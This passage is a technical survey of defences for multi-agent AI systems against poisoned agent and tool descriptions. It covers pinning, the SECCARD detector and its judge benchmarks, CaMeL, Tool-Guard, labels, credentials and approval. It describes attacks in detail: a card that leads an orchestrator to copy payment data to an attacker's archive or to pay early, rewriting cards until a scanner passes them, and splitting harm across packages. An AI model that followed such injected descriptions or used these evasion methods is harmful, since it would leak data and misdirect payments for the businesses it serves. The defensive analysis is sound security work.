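In a rug pull, a provider wins approval with a harmless description and changes it afterwards. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, explains why this works. A typical client stores a record that the user approved a tool of a certain name, but doesn't fetch the full definition again and compare it with the approved one. If the name and version number stay the same, the user sees no new approval request. *MCP-38* adds that current MCP clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

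Pinning protects against changes to a card after approval, which signatures don't do because the provider can sign the new version too. When the manufacturer approves the Translator's card, its software computes a cryptographic hash of the card's canonical form and stores it. The software recomputes the hash each time the orchestrator fetches the card. If the hashes differ, it keeps using the approved copy, or drops the agent, until somebody has reviewed the change.

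The software has to compare hashes of the card's text every time it is about to put the card into a prompt, because a shadowing attack can work without the caller ever invoking the agent. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents, recommends keeping a digest of external connection details so that the caller can check them again before invoking an agent. That is sensible protection against a changed address, but a check at that point is too late to stop shadowing.

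A2A suggests that servers attach a version tag to each card for caching, based on either the card's version number or a hash of its content. Clients can't rely on this tag to detect changes to a card, because the provider's own server supplies it. A dishonest provider can leave the tag unchanged while sending different text to a client that has no cached copy.

Pinning creates ongoing work, since every honest correction to a card also changes the hash. A company with hundreds of remote agents could have to review trivial changes constantly, and people who approve trivial changes all day stop reading them. Refusing updates also causes problems, and Fu and colleagues list delayed updates among the risks of managing cards. One compromise is to pin the free text strictly and handle addresses separately, because addresses may change often for good reasons. *Beyond DNS* envisages some that rotate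 every 5 to 15 minutes.

*MCP-38* also warns of gradual drift, in which a provider makes a series of small changes that each look harmless. A reviewer should therefore compare the new card with both the first approved version and the previous one.

A pinned card can still be malicious if the reviewer missed something the first time. Pinning the description also doesn't stop the agent's behaviour from changing. In *ETDI*'s example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number while its new code searches the user's documents for financial files. The hash of an unchanged description would not reveal that. However, pinning suits shadowing attacks unusually well because the malicious instructions are in the description itself.

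### Replacing free text with a fixed list

The checks so far leave the provider's words in the card. A more drastic approach is to keep those words away from the model.

*Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends a strict schema for tool descriptions and a search for known malicious patterns. A description that fits the schema can still contain an instruction if any field accepts ordinary sentences. To prevent this completely, the provider has to choose from a fixed list of capabilities. The Translator's card would then contain codes for translation, for Polish, German and Spanish as source languages, and for English as the target. The orchestrator's developer would write the sentence that the model reads for each code. Names, keywords and identifiers are also free text, so the developer would have to replace them with internal labels.

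An attacker could then lie only by choosing false codes. The Translator could falsely claim to handle Japanese, but it could not make claims about payment summaries, because there would be no code for them.

This gives up flexibility that is much of the reason for having agent cards. A provider with a new kind of service would have to wait for somebody to add a code. Useful conditions, such as a need to name the source language in each request, would be lost unless the list had a field for them. The orchestrator also couldn't distinguish between two translation agents with the same codes. People would have to agree on the list and maintain it, and A2A has no such list. Ghumare notes that skills have no fixed semantics, so matching a task to an agent takes either a model's judgement or a routing table that the developer builds.

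The manufacturer in the invoice pipeline has only four agents and could write their descriptions by hand in an afternoon. A marketplace in which orchestrators find new agents automatically can't work that way, so a person or program has to judge the advertised text itself.

### How SECCARD works

Alongside their crawl, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues developed SECCARD, a detector that checks cards before an agent reads them. It examines each card in layers and classifies it as benign, suspicious or malicious.

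The first layer is a schema check, which discards any file that is not valid JSON with all eight mandatory fields. This removes error pages and unrelated files but stops hardly any attackers, because they can easily write a valid card.

A stricter schema check could do more harm than good. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a search of 20,185 web hosts belonging to API providers and their services, which found 65 providers with a card. Only 10 passed every structural check, and 41 failed a serious one, including well-known companies such as Cloudflare and Pinecone. Some of those failures may be Lane's mistake, because the checks treat `supportedInterfaces` as an error although version 1.0 of the format requires it. The checks seem to follow an older version. Either way, a strict validator would have rejected many honest providers.

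The second layer has two parts. One applies fixed rules, with no language model involved. It collects all the text in the card, including text in nested fields, and converts lookalike characters to ordinary Latin letters. It then searches for seven groups of indicators:

- commands and text that imitates system messages
- superlatives, comparisons and unsupported performance figures
- references to sensitive actions, such as transferring funds or reading credentials
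- suspicious web addresses
- invisible characters and others that can disguise text
- unusually long descriptions
- skills whose wording has little in common with the agent's description

Each indicator adds to a card's severity score. A total below 3 means benign, 3 to 7 means suspicious, and 8 or more means malicious. One weak indicator is not enough for a warning, but several together are. The poisoned Translator card mentions payments, which might raise its score, but possibly not to 3.

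Rules like these are fast and predictable, and an attacker can't override them with instructions in a card. But they don't take meaning into account. They rated the malicious card from the crawl only "suspicious", and did so because of its superlatives and precise accuracy figure.

The other part of the second layer is a language model that acts as a judge. SECCARD gives it the card's name, description, provider, web addresses and skills, cut off at 6 kilobytes and enclosed in markers that identify the text as untrusted. The judge has no tools, memory or earlier conversation, so card text that takes control of it can't send data anywhere or affect the next verdict.

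Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add that a successful injection against the judge is evidence of malicious intent, but this holds only if somebody notices the injection. An attacker would most likely aim for a "benign" verdict, which looks the same whether or not the injection influenced the judge, and the card would then go on to the orchestrator.

The judge's list of fields also leaves out the descriptions of protocol extensions and login methods, and the 6-kilobyte limit cuts off the end of some long cards, though more than 95% of the crawled cards fit within it. If the orchestrator's software passes the whole file to its model, the model will read text that only the fixed rules have checked. A developer can avoid this by giving the orchestrator exactly the text that the judge approved.

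SECCARD has no built-in policy for combining the two parts or acting on the result. A company might admit benign cards automatically and send the rest to a person.

### How well the judge performs

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards. The first set was the 310 cards from their crawl. Human annotators had labelled 282 of these benign and 28 suspicious or malicious.

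For the second set, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the crawl and made ten altered versions of each, one for each type of manipulation in their classification. They kept the originals as controls, for a total of 660 cards. The third set consisted of 260 malicious or suspicious cards written entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with attacks that ranged from blatant to subtle.

Recall is the share of bad cards that the judge caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cards that it flagged. On the second and third sets, a card labelled malicious counted as caught only if the judge classified it as malicious. A card labelled suspicious counted as caught if the judge classified it as either suspicious or malicious.

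| Judge | Crawled cards: recall | Crawled cards: false positives | Altered cards: recall | Original cards: false positives | Synthetic cards: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
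| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the altered cards with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. With the same instructions, the judges' recall on the synthetic cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, so detection depends heavily on the choice of model. A company that ran a small open-weight model to save money would miss between a third and three-quarters of the attacks.

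High recall can also be misleading. Phi-4 flagged every bad card in the crawl, but also nearly half of the benign ones.

The 1.7% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it represents one card out of 60. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. On all 282 benign cards from the crawl, the same judge raised 14 false alarms, or 5.0%, which is probably the better estimate. The 60 originals also seem to have been unusually easy to classify. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 25.9% of the 282 but only 5.0% of the 60 drawn from them. A random sample would almost never produce a gap that wide, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't explain it.

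Detection also varied with the type of attack. GPT-5.5 caught all the cards with open instructions in both the altered and synthetic sets. Among cards with exaggerated claims meant to win work, it caught 100% of the altered ones but 86% of the synthetic ones, while Phi-4 caught 17% of each.

No category covers text about another agent's work, so the results don't show how well any judge would detect shadowing. The nearest categories are probably open instructions and skills that don't fit the agent's purpose. GPT-5.5 caught each of these at least 95% of the time. The poisoned Translator card might be harder to catch because it has no open command and no extra skill.

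Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report these scores for the judge alone, with none for the fixed rules or for the two parts together. They also tested only detection, not attacks on a working orchestrator. Some of the malicious cards, whether the judges caught them or not, might have had no effect on a real system. The scores therefore don't measure how much SECCARD would reduce successful attacks.

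### Why most flagged cards would be harmless

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one card in 310 is malicious, as in the crawl, and the judge performs at its best rates, catching 97% of malicious cards and flagging 1.7% of harmless ones. Among 310 cards, it would flag an average of 0.97 malicious cards and about 5.3 harmless ones, so about 16% of the flagged cards would be malicious.

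In general, if π is the share of cards that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flagged cards that are malicious is

*r*π / ( *r*π + *f*(1 − π) )

The result is very sensitive to π and *f*. The table keeps recall at 97%.

| Malicious cards | Share of flags that are correct, with 1.7% false positives | With 5.0% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
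| 1 in 310 | 16% | 6% |
| 1 in 50 | 54% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 68% |

Nobody knows which row applies, because the figure of 1 in 310 is based on a single card and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 56.

The calculation also treats the crawl's 27 suspicious cards as harmless. In the actual test, GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of the 310 cards. The annotators had labelled 25 of those 39 suspicious or malicious, so 64% of the warnings were useful to a company that wants to review every doubtful card, but at most one was useful to a company that cares only about clear attacks.

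How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged card. For the manufacturer with four agents, they are a minor nuisance. A person could read six short cards in a few minutes, and with pinning, the judge examines each version only once, which took GPT-5.5 about four and a half seconds. A marketplace with 10,000 cards would have between 170 and 500 honest ones flagged. Rejecting them automatically would shut out real businesses, and sending them all to reviewers would bring back the human step that automatic discovery was supposed to remove.

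### Other detectors and attackers who adapt

Several scanners do similar work for MCP. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, MCP-Scan examines tool descriptions before use and supports pinning and allowlists. Cisco's MCP Scanner combines rules with an analysis of meaning, much as SECCARD does. MCP-Guard sits between the model and its tools as a proxy. MCP-Shield looks specifically for tool shadowing as well as hidden instructions. These scanners would probably need only small changes to work on agent cards, since Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge that eight of their ten types of manipulation carry over directly to MCP.

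A fixed test set doesn't measure how well a detector works against an attacker who rewrites a card until it passes, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who knew which model a company used as its judge could rent the same model and test cards in private. As a rough estimate, if each new wording had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the attacker would need about 33 attempts on average, which would take few model calls. At the 7.7% miss rate on synthetic cards, it would take about 13 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a card that passes must still influence the orchestrator, so the actual number could be much higher. But this kind of automated trial and error worked well in Shi and colleagues' attack on tool selection.

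In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) came closest to an adaptive test, though they studied installable skill packages, not the skills in an agent card. They used an automated system to alter groups of real packages from a public marketplace, and sent any altered package that failed a security scanner back for revision. They then tested the results with other scanners. The altered packages passed almost as often as the untouched originals, at 87% to 94% depending on the scanner, compared with 91% to 97%.

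### Harm divided among several descriptions

The packages passed so easily because no single one contained the whole attack. Zhu and colleagues split each attack across several packages, just over three on average, so that every change looked defensible by itself and the harm appeared only when an agent used the packages together. Their benchmark contains 213 such attacks, which succeeded 89.4% of the time across three agent systems and eight models. That rate is high partly because the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked once.

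The pieces depended on one another. In tests with groups of three packages, restoring any one to its original state cut the success rate to 13–18%.

This is a problem for any detector that reads one description at a time, including SECCARD. SECCARD looks for skills within a single card that become dangerous in combination, and GPT-5.5 caught at least 98% of those. But it doesn't check the other cards in the orchestrator's context. It also doesn't check the orchestrator's standing instructions, which may also contribute to the harm.

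The figures for packages don't apply directly to cards. An agent is supposed to follow a package's instructions and run its code, whereas a card only describes somebody else's service. An attacker would also have to get several cards into the same orchestrator. This could happen because companies often buy a suite of products from one supplier with a single approval. A firm that sold the manufacturer translation, archiving and reporting agents would have three cards in the orchestrator.

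Scanners can check all the descriptions together, as the orchestrator's model will read them, and repeat the check whenever one changes, but this has helped surprisingly little so far. When Zhu and colleagues gave scanners all the packages in a group at once, the scanners still approved 82% to 83% of the altered groups, compared with 83% to 88% of the originals. One scanner approved the same share of both.

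Zhu and colleagues got better results with a more structured check. They had a model summarise what each package does and under what conditions, look for a consequence that no package would produce alone, and describe a situation in which it would occur. The check lowered the share of attacks that escaped detection by more than 30 percentage points when each package built on the one before. It helped less when the packages worked independently, and least when an attack combined both patterns.

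## Limiting what a misled agent can do

If the poisoned Translator card passes every check and its text reaches the orchestrator's model, other controls can still stop the attack by blocking its later steps, even if nobody recognises the card as malicious.

### Planning before the model reads untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides an agent's work between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks every tool call against the developer's policies before making it. Text hidden in an invoice can change a value, such as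 an account number, but it can't add a step to the plan.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests a single agent on office, travel and banking tasks with injected instructions, and completes a comparable share of tasks. CaMeL can reduce task completion much more on a weak model. *ATrust* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 61% of tasks under attack without CaMeL and 37% with it. On travel tasks, the rate fell from 51% to 5%.

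Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, examined what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. In one test, an orchestrator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a colleague a summary on Slack. An instruction planted in the database did not change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added an email to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", a form of forward spread between agents that were each secure on their own.

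Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives every request between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The other carries anything derived from a tool's output, as a variable whose contents that model does not receive. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on tool output. They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

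On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to settle its plan before seeing any data. In the invoice pipeline, the plan would need to include a question to the employee in case the purchase order number was missing.

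None of this helps much against a poisoned card, because Peters-Gill and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted. The orchestrator's privileged model would read the Translator's card before planning and could write the archive address into the plan. Multi-CaMeL would then deliver the address to the Payer through the trusted channel, because it didn't come from a tool's output. Stopping this would require a separate policy on where payment summaries may go.

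*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by planning from the user's request alone. Its planner defines abstract tools, such as one that loads a document and another that summarises text, and writes a program that uses them. The system reads the real tool descriptions only afterwards, to match each abstract tool to an installed one. It then checks the finished plan against the permitted flows of information. The Translator's card could still get the Translator chosen for the translation work, but it couldn't add a recipient to the plan.

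ACE blocked every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions, as well as a new attack that used malicious descriptions to manipulate the planner. These tests used one planning system with several apps, not independent agents. Some risk remains in the matching step, where a model reads the descriptions to translate between the plan's inputs and the real tool's. ACE also relies on the planner to guess what kinds of tools exist. An orchestrator told only to "process this invoice" might not plan to compare it with a purchase order, so the manufacturer would have to put that step in the standing instructions.

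### Keeping one description out of decisions about another

A less drastic approach lets the model read the descriptions but separates them when something looks wrong. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, built a defence called Tool-Guard specifically for shadowing, which they call cross-tool description poisoning. It works in a loop:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
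2. A language model checks whether the call fits the user's request, and whether every argument comes from that request or an earlier result. This checker never sees the tool descriptions.
3. If the call fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate list. The tool may be perfectly honest, but another tool's description may have influenced how the model used it.
4. The model plans again, once with each list, without seeing the descriptions in the other.

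In the invoice pipeline, the checker would find no source for the archive address. Tool-Guard would set the Payer aside, and the model would write a new request without the Translator's card in its context.

Tool-Guard cut the attack success rate from 10.3% to zero with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. When an automated search rewrote the descriptions to get past the defence, the rate was 15.5% without Tool-Guard and 2.1% with it. In a further test with GPT-4o, the checker alone blocked attacks as well as the full Tool-Guard did, but the agent completed only 56% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72% when Tool-Guard also separated the descriptions.

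Tool-Guard used about 45% more tokens on ordinary tasks and took 3.7 times as long overall. A banking task went from 4 seconds to nearly 15. That delay hardly matters when an agent is processing an invoice, but it would annoy someone waiting for a chatbot to reply.

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested single agents with tools. The check would be harder to apply in A2A, because a task for a remote agent is often a paragraph of ordinary language without named arguments. The checker also accepts values from earlier results, so an attacker who could get the archive address into an invoice or a translation might give it a source the checker accepts.

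### Labels that follow the data

Ordinary access control decides whether an agent may use a resource. Information-flow control also tracks what happens to the data afterwards, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains. The software labels each piece of data, and anything derived from that data gets the same label. Rules then restrict where data with a given label may go. The manufacturer might label payment records confidential and allow them to go only to its own staff and the supplier concerned. The Payer's email to the archive would break that rule, however convincing the card was.

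Labels can leave an agent more freedom than CaMeL's quarantined model has. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent that has read untrusted data can still call tools, as long as the labels permit each call.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to whole workflows of cooperating agents. It uses a language model to label the original request, carries the labels across delegations and messages, and holds back irreversible actions until it has traced the path that led to them. It lets sensitive data leave the system only when the task requires it and the destination is authorised.

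Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, although one style of jailbreak raised it to 32.3%. The completion rate for harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%, and SafeFlow added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. These tests used multi-agent systems, but SafeFlow had access to every message and tool call. A2A's remote agents are opaque, so an orchestrator couldn't track a label inside another company's agent without that company's cooperation.

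Labels also tend to spread until they block useful work, a problem known as label creep. Suppose the manufacturer labelled all outside text untrusted and forbade untrusted text from influencing payments. The Translator's card is in the orchestrator's context, so everything the orchestrator wrote would inherit the label, and the Payer could never pay anyone. A rule about where payment records may go would block much less useful work.

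In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep without language models, using 1,000 artificial tasks of 20 tool calls each. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label. With four sensitive calls per task, this share was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages passed through a central orchestrator, as in the invoice pipeline, than in an ideal layout with direct connections. But with direct connections, the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. No layout eliminated label creep, so a practical system needs a safe way to remove labels.

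### Credentials that shrink at each hop

When an orchestrator delegates a task, it often passes on its own permissions or lets the remote agent use broad permissions of its own. A shrinking credential gives the next agent only some of the previous agent's permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two existing token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each delegating agent signs the copy it makes. The verifier then works back through the chain, checking every signature, confirming that each copy is narrower than the one before, and looking for revoked credentials.

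Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes a set of permissions as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*): the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, and the forbidden combinations of actions. Combining the delegating agent's permissions *S*₁ with the receiving agent's role *S*₂ gives

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Permissions can only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate.

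For the Irish supplier's invoice, the first credential might allow one payment up to the invoice amount and one email to the supplier's address on file. The misled orchestrator couldn't add the archive address, because nobody can widen a credential. This works only if the first credential is narrow. If it allows email to any address, the orchestrator can pass that permission to the Payer without breaking any rule. The manufacturer should therefore set the limits from its own records before any model reads a card.

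Checking the chain takes very little time. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a technical report on cA2A, which verified 5,400 generated delegation chains over A2A at about 0.22 milliseconds per hop. Those tests show that the software enforces the limits across several agents, but not how much harm a misled model could do within them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that a few early sources share the idea of shrinking credentials, but it is not a settled consensus.

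Muruaga comes closer to measuring the protection. His system adds two controls to the credential: the list of forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message, and a declaration of what the task should involve. To simulate a fully compromised model, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75–100% of the time without protection, depending on the type of task, and none succeeded with it.

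But the list of combinations has to be complete. Leaving out one pair raised the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent from zero to 39.9%. The list must also suit the agent's job. The Payer has to read payment records and email suppliers, so banning that combination would stop its normal work unless the software treated email to an approved address as a separate type of action.

The completion rate on AgentDojo fell by 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved such actions. These runs involved one agent. Muruaga checked delegation separately with 99 scripted scenarios of two to eight hops, and all gave the expected result.

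### Limits on outgoing connections

The manufacturer could also block network connections to any address not on an approved list. This would have stopped the booking data in Keysight's demonstration from reaching the attacker's web address. The block needs no language model and adds little delay, though someone has to keep the list current. It must also cover redirects, which were the weak point in Google's MCP Toolbox.

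Limits have to cover what an agent sends through an allowed channel as well as which channels it can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. The Payer needs email to notify suppliers, so blocking unknown websites would not stop the archive copy from going out by email. The mail server would have to check each recipient against the supplier records.

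Even then, data can leave through an approved destination. The manufacturer already sends invoices to the Translator, whose card could contain a request for recent payment records "to keep terminology consistent". Measurements of connection limits on their own are hard to find, whether for one agent or several, so the main argument for them is that they are simple.

### Confirmation outside the model's control

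Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence against session smuggling, provided that the approval request does not pass through the model. The software around the agent should pause the action and show the request in a fixed part of the interface or a push notification. If the model wrote the request, it could leave out the archive address, just as Cursor's agent never mentioned the changed email recipient.

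The approval also has to match the action the agent takes. Muruaga's system scores each action by its irreversibility, its potential reach and the sensitivity of the data. An action that scores above a set threshold needs a single-use approval containing a cryptographic hash of the exact action, target and parameters. If the orchestrator added a recipient after the employee approved the payment, the hash would no longer match. The system rejected attempts to reuse an approval, alter the parameters or act after the approval expired, though Muruaga designed these attacks himself.

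Neither Unit 42 nor Muruaga measured how often real people approve a harmful request. The simulated approver in Muruaga's tests recovered about 5 points of lost task completion, but it can't get tired or misread a screen. An employee who sees "archive" beside a payment summary might well assume the accounts department asked for it. People are more likely to approve carelessly when requests are frequent, so the manufacturer could ask for confirmation only when a recipient or bank account is new.

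### Comparing each exchange with the original task

Unit 42 also proposes "context grounding", in which the client records the purpose of the user's request at the start as a "task anchor" and compares each instruction from the remote agent with it. If the conversation drifts too far from the anchor, the client flags a possible hijacking and ends the session. In Unit 42's trading demonstration, this check might well catch the instruction to buy shares, because the user had asked for news.

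An on-topic instruction probably wouldn't stand out. Sending a payment summary to an archive sounds like part of processing an invoice, and the clarifying questions in Unit 42's data theft demonstration could pass as preparation for a market briefing. Lisichkin's attack on Google's repository shows that attackers can learn to stay on topic.

Unit 42 gives no test results for the proposal. The nearest measurement is of Muruaga's declared tasks, which check actions against a fixed list and don't judge the meaning of a conversation. They helped cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of other unwanted changes from 90.5% to 12.1%. But 18 attacks in the whole AgentDojo test still succeeded, and in 14 of them the attacker wanted the same type of action that the user's task required.

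### When the attacker asks for something permitted

Suppose the attacker rewrites the Translator's card to include the false claim that the company pays all suppliers on the day their invoices arrive. The Irish supplier's invoice is genuine but not due for 60 days, and the orchestrator asks the Payer to pay it today. The supplier is on the approved list, the account and amount are right, and no data leaves the company, but paying early leaves the manufacturer short of cash. The attacker may have an accomplice at the supplier who wants the money early.

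| Control | Copy of the summary to the archive | Early payment to an approved supplier |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL or multi-CaMeL with no extra policies | Not blocked, because the planner reads the card | Not blocked, for the same reason |
| Planning from the request alone, as in ACE | Keeps the address out of the plan | Keeps the card's payment rule out of the plan |
| Tool-Guard | Rejects the orchestrator's request, because the address has no source | May reject the request if the checker notices the due date |
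| Label on payment records | Blocks the Payer's email | No effect |
| Shrinking credential | Blocks the Payer's email if the first credential names the allowed recipients | No effect unless the credential also fixes the date |
| Outgoing-connection limit | Blocks the email at the mail server | No effect |
| Confirmation outside the model | Lets the employee refuse before the Payer acts | Helps only if the screen shows both the payment date and the due date |
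| Comparison with the original task | Probably not blocked | Probably not blocked |

In Muruaga's results, 60.4% of the 510 InjecAgent attacks that aim at direct harm instead of data theft still succeeded with the full list of forbidden combinations in place. Each successful attack needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. Muruaga treats checking the details of individual actions as outside his system's scope.

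A conventional program could do that job here. The Payer's software could refuse any payment more than a few days before the due date, and read that date from the Checker's record, not from the orchestrator's message. It could also require proof that the Checker had approved the invoice, which would block the payment if instructions in a card had led the orchestrator to skip the check. Rules like these take few resources and don't depend on a model's judgement, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

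### What a general-purpose guardrail caught

A ready-made filter is easier to install than most of these controls. Li and colleagues tested one, NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, on four of the six attacks in A2ASecBench. Without the filter, all four had succeeded every time. The table gives their success rates with it in place.

| Attack | Travel | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A returned document contains a harmful script | 94% | 93% | 91% |
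| Many tasks wait for input that never comes | 91% | 85% | 90% |
| Tasks depend on one another in an endless loop | 66% | 73% | 70% |
| A request points an agent to an internal address | 37% | 23% | 48% |

The guardrail did best on internal addresses, which Li and colleagues attribute to the addresses' obvious form. Its position next to the user probably helped too, since these addresses arrived in the user's own request. A filter that reads individual messages has little to detect when an attacker fills a queue with unfinished tasks, because that attack requires no suspicious text.

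Li and colleagues left both card attacks out of this test, so it provides no evidence on poisoned cards. A guardrail in that position probably wouldn't have received the cards anyway, because the host fetches them directly from remote agents.

### Protection in the protocol or around it

Li and colleagues conclude that securing these systems is "primarily a protocol-semantics problem, not just a prompt-safety issue". They want a secure version of A2A with verifiable cards, registered identities and proof of an agent's capabilities, and compare this to how HTTPS strengthened HTTP. They argue that guardrails don't account for the protocol's states and roles, so without a secure protocol each company would have to fix the same weaknesses itself.

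Unit 42 puts most of its defences in the client's own software, while Muruaga uses a gateway that every tool call must pass through. Protocol proposals have less evidence behind them so far. Anbiaee and colleagues describe one set of suggested refinements to A2A as "largely conceptual and example-driven".

Another of Li and colleagues' results arguably supports Unit 42. They rebuilt three of their attacks in LangGraph, a framework for building agents that doesn't use A2A, and all three succeeded every time, so improving A2A would not have prevented them. The two sides disagree less than it seems, though, because Li and colleagues also recommend gateways and stricter instructions for the host agent.

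Whether a defence against shadowing needs a new standard depends mostly on who runs the agent with the dangerous permission. No protocol can determine whether the manufacturer archives its payment summaries, and a verified card can still contain the false claim. But the manufacturer runs its own Payer, so it can already restrict email recipients and payment dates. If another company ran the Payer, the two would need a shared format for credentials and labels, and a way to separate instructions from data in a request. Only a protocol can standardise these, and both companies would have to enforce them.
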